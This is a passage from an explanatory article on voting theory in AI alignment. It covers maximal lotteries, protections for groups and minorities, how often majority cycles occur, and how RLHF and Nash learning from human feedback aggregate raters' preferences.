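Average utility does not reflect how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first, as would someone who maximises the product of people's utilities (Nash welfare). One comparison per person is not enough information to make this choice, because a population that is indifferent between two responses produces the same 50–50 result as one that is bitterly divided. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions, because they show which opinions are held by the same people. A maximal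 lottery cannot use this information, since it depends only on the margins, which combine everyone's comparisons into totals.

### Groups that the average hides

A guarantee for the whole population does not extend to the groups within it. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data, computed a maximal lottery for the whole population, and checked how well it served six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They limited how far every lottery could depart from giving each coffee an equal chance.

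Each group's ratio is the average rating under its own best lottery divided by the average rating it actually got. The worst-served group's ratio averaged 1.28 under the maximal lottery and 1.12 when each coffee had an equal chance. The maximal lottery raised the average rating across the population but left several groups worse off than equal chances would have.

Brodkey and colleagues then learned a separate lottery for each group and gave each person a blend of the lotteries for all their groups, which reduced the worst ratio to 1.08. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The worst ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.07. The method works for responses, which can vary between users, but not for a constitution that everyone has to share.

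Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, look for a single lottery that no group finds too bad. They study the ranking of language models, where the options are the models themselves. One of their examples has three models and two groups of users:

| | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against Model 2 | 80–20 | 80–20 |
| Model 2 against Model 3 | 80–20 | 80–20 |
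| Model 1 against Model 3 | 80–20 | 20–80 |

If most users are English speakers, Model 1 beats both others overall and gets 100% of the probability, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to it. A robust lottery instead maximises its worst result across all groups and rival models. Here it selects Model 1 with probability 2/3 and Model 2 with probability 1/3. Against any single model, an average of at least 40% of each group then prefers the lottery's draw, compared with 20% if Model 1 is always selected. However, 60% of all comparisons favour Model 1 over the draw, so the rule no longer always selects the Condorcet winner. It also fails reinforcement.

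The main dataset came from LMArena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 votes on 23 models, collected between April and July 2025, and grouped them by the language of the prompt. English accounted for about 70% of the votes, and Polish, Russian and Chinese for the rest. The ordinary maximal lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the strongest model overall but did much worse in some languages. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

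On votes not used to compute it, the robust lottery improved the result for the worst-served group and slightly worsened it for the best-served groups. It was also more stable. Its win rate was only about 2 percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used to compute it, compared with about 6 points lower for the ordinary maximal lottery. The robust lottery brought similar improvements when users were grouped by ethnicity in another dataset, HUMAINE, and when data were grouped by type of task.

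They also measured how often two different language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, would disagree about which of two models was better. For the five most divisive pairs of models, the groups would disagree between 42% and 47% of the time. These figures are based on few votes. In the most divisive pair, Chinese, Polish and Russian users preferred Gemini 2.0 Flash to Claude Opus 4, and English users preferred Opus, but these results come from only 32 comparisons in the first three languages combined and 54 in English.

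Developers who use robust lotteries have to choose which groups to protect, and a minority that nobody has identified gets no protection. They also have to decide how much a group's size should matter. In the strongest form of the rule, the Chinese-language users, with 7% of the votes, get as much protection as the English-language users, with 70%. A weaker form limits how far the groups' weights can move from their shares of the votes.

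### Sharing power in proportion to votes

Random dictatorship gives each group exactly its share, but it requires data on people's first choices. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that pairwise comparisons added up over all raters are not enough to work out those first choices. For example, every pair is tied if one voter ranks A over B over C and another ranks C over B over A, but also if the rankings are B over A over C and C over A over B. Random dictatorship would give A half the probability in the first case and none in the second. The paper therefore looks for weaker forms of proportionality that a developer can achieve with such data.

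Random dictatorship also ignores compromises. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig et al., 2020) addresses this with a method called MaxParC, which lets voters approve an option on condition that enough others do. It then draws a voter at random and selects the most widely approved of the options that this voter approves. A group with 49% of the votes can still secure 49% of the probability for its favourite, but it can also give up that share for a compromise that the other side accepts.

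Nash welfare gives similar results without conditional approvals, but it requires utilities. To compare these rules, suppose that 51 voters value A at 1 and B at 0, and 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. In a second case, everyone also values a compromise, C, at 0.9.

| Rule | A and B only | With C added |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | A | A |
| Maximal lottery-lottery | A | A |
| Random dictatorship | A 51%, B 49% | A 51%, B 49% |
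| MaxParC | A 51%, B 49% | C, if everyone agrees to approve it |
| Highest Nash welfare | A 51%, B 49% | C |

In the second case, maximal lotteries select A, with an average utility of 0.51, even though C would give 0.9. MaxParC and Nash welfare select the compromise, but they leave the decision to chance when there isn't one, and they give every small group some chance of getting an outcome that everyone else finds appalling. Nash welfare also depends on what counts as zero utility, so voters have a reason to misstate their zero point.

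If the result can contain several options, a group's share can be a number of places instead of a probability. Suppose voters choose ten principles for a constitution from a long list, and 30 out of 100 rank the same three principles above all others. A classic condition, proportionality for solid coalitions, requires the constitution to include all three. But the group loses this guarantee if even one member ranks some other principle in their top three. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, show how to relax the condition so that the group loses at most one place for each such outside principle. They also show that a smaller loss can't always be guaranteed.

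The drawback is that the chosen principles may contradict each other. If a constitution includes one principle to take sides and another to stay neutral, the choice between them is only postponed. Choosing several options works better for responses because, as Halpern and colleagues mention, a model can show several answers at once.

### Letting minorities veto

A minority that fears a particular outcome may care more about preventing it than about getting its favourite. The economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core gives each group the power to block options in proportion to its size. A group with a share *s* of the voters can block an option if there is a set of options that every member prefers to it, and that set contains more than a share 1 − *s* of all the options. Moulin proved that at least one option is always left unblocked.

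In the essay vote, only B, the essay with the opposing case attached, survives. The 42 voters who rank the plain essay last can block it, because they prefer two thirds of the options to it and need more than 58%. The 69 voters who prefer B to the refusal can block the refusal, because they prefer one third of the options to it and need more than 31%. No group is large enough to block B. In the second case in the table above, the 49 voters can block A and the 51 can block B, which leaves the compromise. But this protection depends on which options are on the ballot. If A and B are the only options, the 49 cannot block A, because they prefer only half of the options to it.

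*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, applies the veto core to statements written by a language model, weighting each statement by how often the model produces it. Suppose the model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time, and a slim majority prefers the insult. Schulze's method and maximal lotteries both choose the insult, because they ignore clones, so extra copies of the neutral summary make no difference. The veto core lets any group with more than 1% of the voters block the insult.

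This gives a great deal of power to whoever controls the language model. If the model wrote insults 99% of the time, any group of more than 1% of voters that preferred insults could block the neutral summary. Chooi and colleagues accept that the mix of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters, and suggest that a base model, not yet trained on human preferences, may be neutral enough in many cases.

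Vetoes can also remove popular options. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) describes a vote in which nearly everyone approves of nearly every option, yet the only option left in the veto core is one nobody approves of. In the paper's version of the veto core, people state which options they find acceptable, and only those who find an option unacceptable can help block it. A further version makes a group's power to block depend on how much approval the options have, which makes it harder for a small group to remove a popular option.

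These rules produce a list of permitted options and leave the final choice to another procedure. That procedure could be a maximal lottery, which would let the majority decide only among options that no minority had blocked. The version that only lets people block options they find unacceptable always leaves at least one option, because it blocks nothing that Moulin's veto core would keep. The version that weighs approval also drops every option that fewer than half the voters approve of, so its list can be empty, in which case the organisers would need a fallback.

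## How often would the rule leave the outcome to chance?

A maximal lottery leaves the outcome to chance only when there is no Condorcet winner. In that case, if the number of voters is odd and no voter ranks options as tied, it divides the probability among three or more options. Random outcomes are less common than majority cycles, because a cycle among losing options doesn't affect the result.

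### Simulated voters

Brandl and colleagues estimated the frequency by simulation, drawing 100,000 random profiles for each combination of 5, 11 or 21 options and 5, 51 or 501 voters. They used a model called impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible tally of how many voters hold each ranking is equally likely. With 11 or 21 options, there are so many possible rankings that this is almost the same as having every voter rank the options at random.

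| Options | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

The table gives the share of profiles that have a Condorcet winner. In those profiles, the lottery selects that winner with certainty. The share depends much more on the number of options than on the number of voters.

When the lottery uses chance, it usually chooses among only a few options. With 21 options and 501 voters, the margin version gave positive probability to three options in 47.8% of profiles, to five in 18.3%, and to seven or more in 3.0%. The average was 2.87 options, compared with 3.18 for the sign version.

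Even these numbers can overstate the role of chance, since one option may have nearly all the probability. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, 49 of 100 voters rank c over a over b, 48 rank a over b over c, and 3 rank b over c over a. The majorities form a cycle, but a beats b by 94 votes, while the other two margins are only 2 and 4. The margin version chooses c with probability 94%, b with 4%, and a with 2%. The sign version chooses each option with probability one third, including b, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b.

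Brandl and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds, because real voters agree with each other more than random ones do.

### Real elections

The largest study of national elections, *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025), found almost no cycles. It examined surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with an average of about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and Barbaro and Kurella converted the ratings into rankings. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a majority cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. Only one of the 41 presidential elections did (Peru, 2011), and weighting the survey to correct for underrepresented groups removed that cycle. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle (0.06%).

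These are survey answers rather than ballots, and nobody rated more than nine options, but ranked ballots from public elections give similar results. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service that uses Condorcet's method, analysed 10,354 non-political polls. He found cycles in 17% of the polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. A panel of a dozen people choosing principles for an AI might therefore need the lottery fairly often, while a public consultation with thousands of participants probably wouldn't.

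### Why electorates rarely go round in circles

If preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite is always the Condorcet winner, so the rule never leaves the outcome to chance. Real voters' preferences aren't exactly single-peaked. With thousands of voters, almost every possible ranking will have at least one supporter. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that the one earlier study to measure how far elections are from being single-peaked found that most were far from it.

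Barbaro and Kurella argue that a rough version of the condition is enough, in which the middle party of any three should come last less often than the other two. This worked in the 2017 Dutch election even though the pairwise results were close. Among the survey's 938 respondents, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Reversing both of the first two results would have created a cycle.

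However, few voters push both results in that direction. Extra left-wing respondents would help GroenLinks against the VVD, but most of them would also help D66 against the VVD. Only 50 respondents ranked GroenLinks over the VVD over D66, the one strict ranking that pushes both results towards a cycle. About 80% had single-peaked rankings of the three parties. Fewer than 20% put D66 last, whereas 31% put the compromise last in the essay vote.

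Opinions about AI may vary along more than one dimension. People who want a model to answer medical questions freely may or may not want it to make crude jokes, so draft constitutions that cover both subjects differ in at least two ways. In theory, a Condorcet winner is then unlikely unless voters' opinions have a symmetry that large electorates almost never have. But Barbaro and Kurella found a Condorcet winner in almost every election they studied, even though they needed two dimensions to describe voters' ratings in 34% of the elections and three in 49%.

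### Why theory predicts cycles among AI responses

An election has a few candidates and many voters, but in AI training there may be thousands of possible responses to a prompt and only a few raters. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that under some assumptions cycles then become almost certain. With n responses, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

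1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

The theorem assumes that at least three raters rank all the responses, independently of each other and without ties. Each rater draws a ranking in one of two ways. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a weight between two fixed positive bounds, which don't depend on the number of responses. The rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on.

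A simple argument gives the exponential rate for impartial culture. If three raters rank the responses and we divide the responses into separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 99 responses there are 33 groups, and the chance that at least one forms a cycle is about 85%. With 300 responses it is 99.7%. This counts only cycles within the groups, so the true probabilities are higher.

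Liu and colleagues use the result to criticise reward models. Scores cannot be cyclic, so whenever majority preferences form a cycle, any reward model must contradict at least one majority.

The lottery leaves the outcome to chance only if there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues show that Condorcet winners disappear much more slowly than cycles appear. With three raters and n responses, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it. For larger panels the rate gets closer to 1/n. The probability still falls to zero if some raters have arbitrary preferences, as long as more than half follow the Luce model.

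These results describe small panels of raters and do not show that the public's preferences are cyclic. Under the Luce model, the share of people who prefer one response to another depends only on the two responses' weights, and in a large enough population the higher-weighted response wins each one-to-one vote. If all the weights differ, the population has a Condorcet winner and no cycles. Cycles appear in the panels because a few randomly chosen raters do not represent the population accurately.

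Suppose one response has twice the weight of every other, so each rater has a two-thirds chance of preferring it to any given rival. A majority of a three-rater panel then prefers it to that rival 74% of the time, so with enough rivals it will almost certainly lose to at least one. With 1,001 raters, however, it would almost certainly beat all of a million rivals. The near-certain loss therefore depends on the number of raters staying fixed as the number of responses grows, which is realistic for RLHF but not for a large public vote.

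### What researchers have measured

Very little research has measured how often people's judgments of AI form cycles. The closest evidence on human votes comes from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), which uses votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 32 models.

Xing tested whether a single score for each model could explain how often it beat the others. If 60% of voters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, scores of the kind used in RLHF predict that 69% will prefer A to C. Variation that no set of scores can fit counts as cyclic. It made up 4.2% of the total variation in Xing's data, measured on a logarithmic scale. Random noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average, and at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

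This is evidence of a real but small departure from a single scale, not a count of majority cycles. If 60% of voters in the example above preferred A to C, instead of 69%, there would be a cyclic part, but A would still beat both other options. Xing also could not check for a Condorcet winner, because the data covered only 74 of the 496 possible pairs of models. The votes came from different people and prompts, and pooling them can itself produce cyclic patterns.

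Other studies come no closer to measuring how often people's preferences cycle:

- The maximal lottery that Khalaf and colleagues computed from LMArena votes did not need chance, but that is one result about whole models, not about responses to a prompt.
- In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the voters are tests, each of which ranks AI systems by their scores. Across 54 Atari games, no two games ranked eight game-playing programs in the same order, yet one program beat all the others. GPT-4 did the same among 25 language models on eight tasks.
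- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) uses performance measures as the voters, such as accuracy, speed and length of output. It found a cycle among language models in 51 of 57 exam subjects. However, it tried every set of three measures from a list of six and looked for a cycle among any three models, so it had many chances to find one.
- The "cyclic preference" data in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) contain cycles by design. The researchers selected responses whose ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness could form a cycle, in order to test whether their model could learn it.

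None of these studies counts majority cycles in human votes on responses to the same prompt, or on written principles. Cycles in such votes could be close to nonexistent, as in national elections, or much more common.

### False cycles

A sample of comparisons can show a cycle even if the population has none. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 69% prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. If a developer asks different people about each pair, the chance of a false cycle depends on how many people judge each pair.

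| Comparisons per pair | Chance of a false cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 101 | Less than 0.1% |

Close contests make the problem worse. If people are evenly split on every pair and a separate sample judges each pair, the majority results form a cycle 25% of the time. Asking each person to rank all three responses reduces the risk, because no single ballot can then contain a cycle. Even if everyone ranks them at random, a large group produces a cycle only about 9% of the time. Single comparisons, the usual data in RLHF, are therefore more likely to produce false cycles than ranked ballots are.

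Sampling can also hide a real cycle. In the essay vote, 58% prefer A to B. If 25 randomly chosen people compared the two, B would win about one time in five and would then usually look like the Condorcet winner.

Developers can check for both errors by repeating the calculation on resampled data. Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 samples from each survey's respondents. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, no sample produced a cycle. In the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of the samples had no cycle, even before weighting. If a developer's lottery changes from one option to three in many of the samples, the developer has too little data to tell whether chance is needed.

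More data will not correct errors that all raters share. Xing points out that people may miss a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, or favour an answer in a familiar format. If such biases differ from one pair of answers to the next, they can create a cycle that persists however many people vote.

A small change in who votes can also determine whether the outcome is left to chance. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues with English-speaking and Spanish-speaking users, Model 1 is chosen with 100% probability if 51% of users speak English. If 51% speak Spanish, the majority preferences form a cycle, and Models 1 and 3 each have a 49.5% chance of being chosen.

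### A few principles or every possible answer

A vote on a handful of principles resembles an ordinary election. With five options and 501 voters who rank them at random, the rule would pick a winner without chance in about three quarters of cases, and real opinions should raise that share considerably. If people only agree or disagree with each principle, and the organisers compare the principles by those answers, the majority preferences cannot form a cycle. A vote on complete constitutions is less predictable because there are many more options and they differ in several ways at once.

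When the options are responses, their number is practically unlimited. Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat every possible text up to a maximum length as an option. If a model's vocabulary has 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible texts that are 100 units long. Nearly all of them are gibberish that would lose to any sensible answer, but a huge number of good answers would differ only slightly in wording. No single one is likely to beat all the others, so the lottery would probably leave the outcome to chance for most open-ended prompts.

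Much of this randomness would be harmless. If a model can decline to write the one-sided essay in a thousand slightly different ways, it matters little which one the lottery picks. These versions are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In that case, the lottery leaves the choice among the few kinds of response, such as writing the essay or declining, to chance only if the majorities among those kinds form a cycle.

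## What happens when a language model is trained towards a maximal lottery?

Hoang, who analysed the sign version as a voting rule, barely mentioned randomised rules in his writing on AI alignment. *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (Hoang, 2018, revised 2020) divides the work into five steps: collecting data, inferring the state of the world, scoring how desirable each possible state is, turning the scores into rewards, and learning to act on those rewards. Social choice belongs to the scoring step because people disagree about what is desirable.

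Hoang singles out majority judgment, a rule proposed by Balinski and Laraki. Each person grades an option, and the group's grade is the median. Hoang doubts that one person's grade of 5 means the same as another's. He also points out that people cannot vote directly on an algorithm's settings, since an algorithm with d parameters has roughly 2^d possible settings. One answer is virtual democracy, in which researchers learn a separate model of each person's preferences and let the models vote. They have tried this on dilemmas for self-driving cars, kidney exchange and food donation.

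Maximal lotteries reached language models through game theory. In December 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced a method (NLHF) that trains a model by making it compete against other versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues later proved that the ideal result of this training is a maximal lottery, and proposed maximal lotteries as a replacement for RLHF.

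### What a reward model learns

In RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model to raters' comparisons. The reward model gives each response y a score r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))). The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started from.

In the ideal case, the scores rank responses by Borda count, because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one. If the reward model predicted too few wins for a response, raising its score would improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

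This averaging loses the cycle in the hundred essay voters' preferences. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for the plain essay (A), 0.26 for the refusal (C) and 0.35 for the essay with the opposing case (B). These scores predict that 41% of voters prefer A to B, but 58% do. The predictions for B over C and C over A are also about 17 percentage points too low, because no set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

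Training the language model on these scores can turn small gaps between them into large gaps in behaviour. With ideal training, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(βr), where r is the response's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from the base model. If the base model is equally likely to write each of the three responses, then at β = 10 the trained model writes B 70% of the time, C 27% and A 2%. At β = 50, it writes B 99% of the time.

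The ranking also depends on which responses the raters see. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as its win rate against responses drawn the way the developer draws them, often from the model itself. Suppose the model gives one of the three responses 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, and the developer draws both responses in each comparison from the model.

| Usual response | Average win rate of A | Of B | Of C | Highest score |
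|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48.5% | 45.5% | 66.5% | C |
| B | 54.1% | 51.1% | 37.1% | A |
| C | 32.4% | 64.4% | 50.4% | B |

The voters are the same throughout the table, but each response comes first in one row because the reward model gives the highest score to whichever response beats the most common one. A maximal lottery depends only on the margins, so it would be the same in all three rows.

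Halpern and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that the Borda count tends to choose broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority likes and many others reject. Critics reply that this favours bland responses.

### One rater or several

Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which gives all three essay responses the same score. With equal scores and a penalty for moving away from the base model, ideal training leaves the model unchanged. It gives each response as often as it did before the developer collected any votes.

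Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend ordinary reward models in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They note that most pairs get only one judgment, because hiring a second rater for each pair would double the cost. They prove that when each pair is judged only once, the reward model gives its highest score to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice even though it fails so many axioms.

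But the theorem is about the Condorcet winner among the recorded judgments, which may differ from the population's. In the vote on colours, three of the five people rank blue first, two rank it last, and all five prefer red to green. If we independently pick one person at random to judge each pair, blue wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Red always beats green and beats blue 40% of the time, so red is the recorded winner more often than blue, the true Condorcet winner. In the remaining 24% of cases, the judgments form a cycle.

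Sometimes one rater judges all the responses to a prompt, and the recorded Condorcet winner is then that person's favourite. For example, in a procedure that OpenAI researchers described in 2022, raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time.

Xiao and colleagues say RLHF behaves well largely by accident, because budgets are limited. For developers who can afford several raters per pair, they recommend taking the majority's choice before fitting the scores, which they call Copeland RLHF. This method finds the population's Condorcet winner if there are enough raters, but it cannot choose between three options in a cycle.

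### Replacing scores with a contest

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the first. This model can represent a cycle, because it does not have to place responses on a single scale. The developer then looks for a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, that does as well as possible against its toughest rival:

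max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′.

This is the two-player game behind the maximal lottery, with win rates in place of margins. With n voters, the win rate of x over y is 1/2 + M(x, y)/(2n), so the best strategy is the same in both games, because dividing every payoff by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change it. In the essay vote, a model that follows the maximal lottery wins exactly half its comparisons with any rival, while a model that always writes B wins 42% of its comparisons with one that always writes A.

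The two solutions coincide for a single prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for diverging from the base model. Each prompt then has its own lottery. A real language model uses the same network for every prompt, and its preference model was trained on only a few comparisons, so training can at best approximate these lotteries.

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) calls such a near miss an ε-maximal lottery, meaning a policy that wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with any rival. A developer who measures only win rates could miss large differences in behaviour between such a policy and the maximal lottery. In the essay vote, a model that gives each response a third of the time wins at least 46.3% of its comparisons with any rival, but it declines about twice as often as the maximal lottery.

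When people vote on written principles, the developer can compute the maximal lottery directly from the ballots, draw a constitution from it once, and then train the model to follow that constitution. The developer does not need to train the model towards the lottery itself.

### Raters who have no preference

Some raters like two responses equally. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the game yields a maximal lottery if each of these raters counts as half a vote for either response, so that the payoff of x against y is

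P(x preferred to y) + ½ P(no preference).

The usual NLHF formula, by contrast, has only the first term. Suppose 40% of people prefer x, 30% prefer y and 30% have no preference. Taken literally, the formula without the second term gives a model a score of zero when its rival writes the same response. The best strategy is then to write x only three sevenths of the time, even though more people prefer x. When the second term is included, so that ties count as half votes, the best strategy is always to write x.

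The problem may not arise in practice because most datasets record only which response the rater selected. If people with no preference choose at random, half of them select each response, and the data already contain the missing term. This doesn't hold if undecided raters tend to select the response they see first, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues advise developers to show each pair in random order.

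### Training by self-play

A developer cannot list every possible response and solve for the probabilities directly, so NLHF methods use self-play, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how they compare. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Maura-Rivero and colleagues used, each response's reward is its average win rate against the others in the batch. The developer updates the model to make high-reward responses more likely, then repeats the process with new responses.

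The reward is again an average win rate, but the opponents change as the model does. If the essay model mostly writes A, the reward favours C. Once it mostly writes C, the reward favours B, and once it mostly writes B, the reward favours A. The model can keep cycling, even though its average behaviour over many rounds approaches the maximal lottery. SPO therefore returns a mixture of all the versions it has trained, which would be awkward to store and run for a large model.

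Other methods are designed to make the final version itself converge. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* introduces Nash-MD, in which the current model competes against a blend of itself and an earlier model, and proves that the final version converges in a simplified setting where every response has its own adjustable probability. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple form of self-play converges with high probability in a more realistic setting where responses share parameters, but also finds a possible source of instability. Its remedy, Nash Prox, adds a stabilising step to the updates.

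### The pull of the base model

NLHF normally includes the same kind of penalty as RLHF. Each player loses points for moving away from the base model, in proportion to a number τ. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, even when ties would otherwise allow several maximal lotteries. At this equilibrium, the probability of a response y is proportional to

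(its probability under the base model) × e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is its win rate against the trained model. The result is no longer a function of the votes alone. Suppose the base model declines to write the one-sided essay 80% of the time and gives each of the other responses 10%.

| | A (write it) | B (add the other side) | C (decline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 10% | 80% |
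| τ = 0.1 | 5% | 38% | 57% |
| τ = 0.01 | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| No penalty (maximal lottery) | 38% | 46% | 16% |

At τ = 0.1, training makes the plain essay rarer, although the voters' lottery would make it almost four times as common as it was before training. The model still declines so often that most of the probability C loses goes to B, which beats C.

The penalty also reduces the effect of narrow majorities. If 51% of people prefer x to y and the base model is equally likely to write either, a model trained with τ = 0.01 writes x 73% of the time instead of always. If 60% prefer x, it writes x more than 99.9% of the time.

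Developers keep the penalty because it preserves fluency and limits the damage from errors in the preference model. In social choice terms, it also gives weight to people who never voted. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a base model, before preference training, to a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote its training text and the most prolific writers have the most votes. A strong penalty keeps the trained model's output distribution close to the base model's.

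### Three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters. They used the pretrained version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and asked it for its favourite colour. For each experiment, they invented a population of voters and generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and asking a random voter to choose. They trained one copy of Gemma as a reward model and a second copy to maximise the reward model's scores, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained a third copy by self-play.

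| Voters | RLHF with PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rank red, green, blue; 3 rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same voters without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| 3 voters in a cycle | One colour, here green | About a third each |

In the first row, red narrowly wins the Borda count, 7 to 6, and PPO trains the model to choose red almost every time. The majorities here do not form a cycle, and Liu and colleagues prove that when there are no cycles or ties, some set of scores ranks every pair of options as the majority does. Such scores exist for these five voters, but fitting a reward model does not find them. The best-fitting scores predict that 58% of voters prefer red to blue, when in fact 60% prefer blue.

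Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the choice of red counterintuitive, but one argument for it is that everyone ranks red first or second, while two of the five voters rank blue last. The experiment shows that the two methods follow different rules, but not that either serves these voters better.

In the third row, the three colours have equal Borda counts, so chance differences in training decide which one PPO favours. Choosing an arbitrary winner with near certainty is hard to defend on any view. But an equal split is weak evidence that self-play finds maximal lotteries, because the training setup already encouraged one. The researchers made a tenth of each training batch a uniform sample of the three colours and raised a setting that rewards varied output. A cycle with unequal margins, like the essay vote, would have been a better test, because the correct answer there is 38%, 46% and 16%,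 which encouraging variety in general would not produce.

The comparison was also uneven because PPO relied on a learned reward model, while self-play used the dataset's vote shares directly and so could not be affected by errors in a preference model. Neither method penalized divergence from the base model. Above all, the task was to choose one of three words in reply to a single prompt, so it did not test whether a model can learn from sparse votes, generalize to new prompts, or balance whole answers that differ in many ways.

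### Tests on longer answers

The tests closest to real use had models summarise text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that in the experiments of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, one version of Nash-MD beat a model trained by RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Versions of T5X-Large wrote the summaries, and another language model, PaLM 2, judged them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also report that the preference model agreed with human ratings more often than the reward model did. They cite a second study, on the same set of summaries, in which PaLM 2 preferred a related method called Online IPO to RLHF.

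A win rate of 59.8% is a solid advantage, but it is weak evidence about voting rules. People largely agree on what makes a good summary, so cycles may have played no part. NLHF could have won because its preference model was more accurate or because its training worked better. To test the voting rule itself, researchers would need to use prompts on which majority preferences are known to form a cycle, and compare how often the model gives each kind of answer with that answer's probability in the lottery.

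### One answer for everyone

Training towards a maximal lottery does not guarantee varied answers. Without a penalty, an ideally trained NLHF model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The model always gives the fourth response, even though opinion is split almost evenly on every pair.

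Liu and colleagues still see NLHF as an improvement, because a fully optimised RLHF model tends to produce only one response whether or not there is a Condorcet winner. Their theory predicts that Condorcet winners are rare among many responses, so they expect NLHF to preserve minority preferences more often. How much it helps depends on how often real majorities conflict, which researchers have hardly measured. Even in a cycle, the lottery can give little weight to what a minority wants. For example, the 31 essay voters who most want the model to decline get their way 16% of the time.

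Some researchers do not want the model to randomise. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that an NLHF model has to when no response has majority support against each of the others. It replaces NLHF's simultaneous contest between two policies with a sequential one, in which one policy moves first and the other responds.

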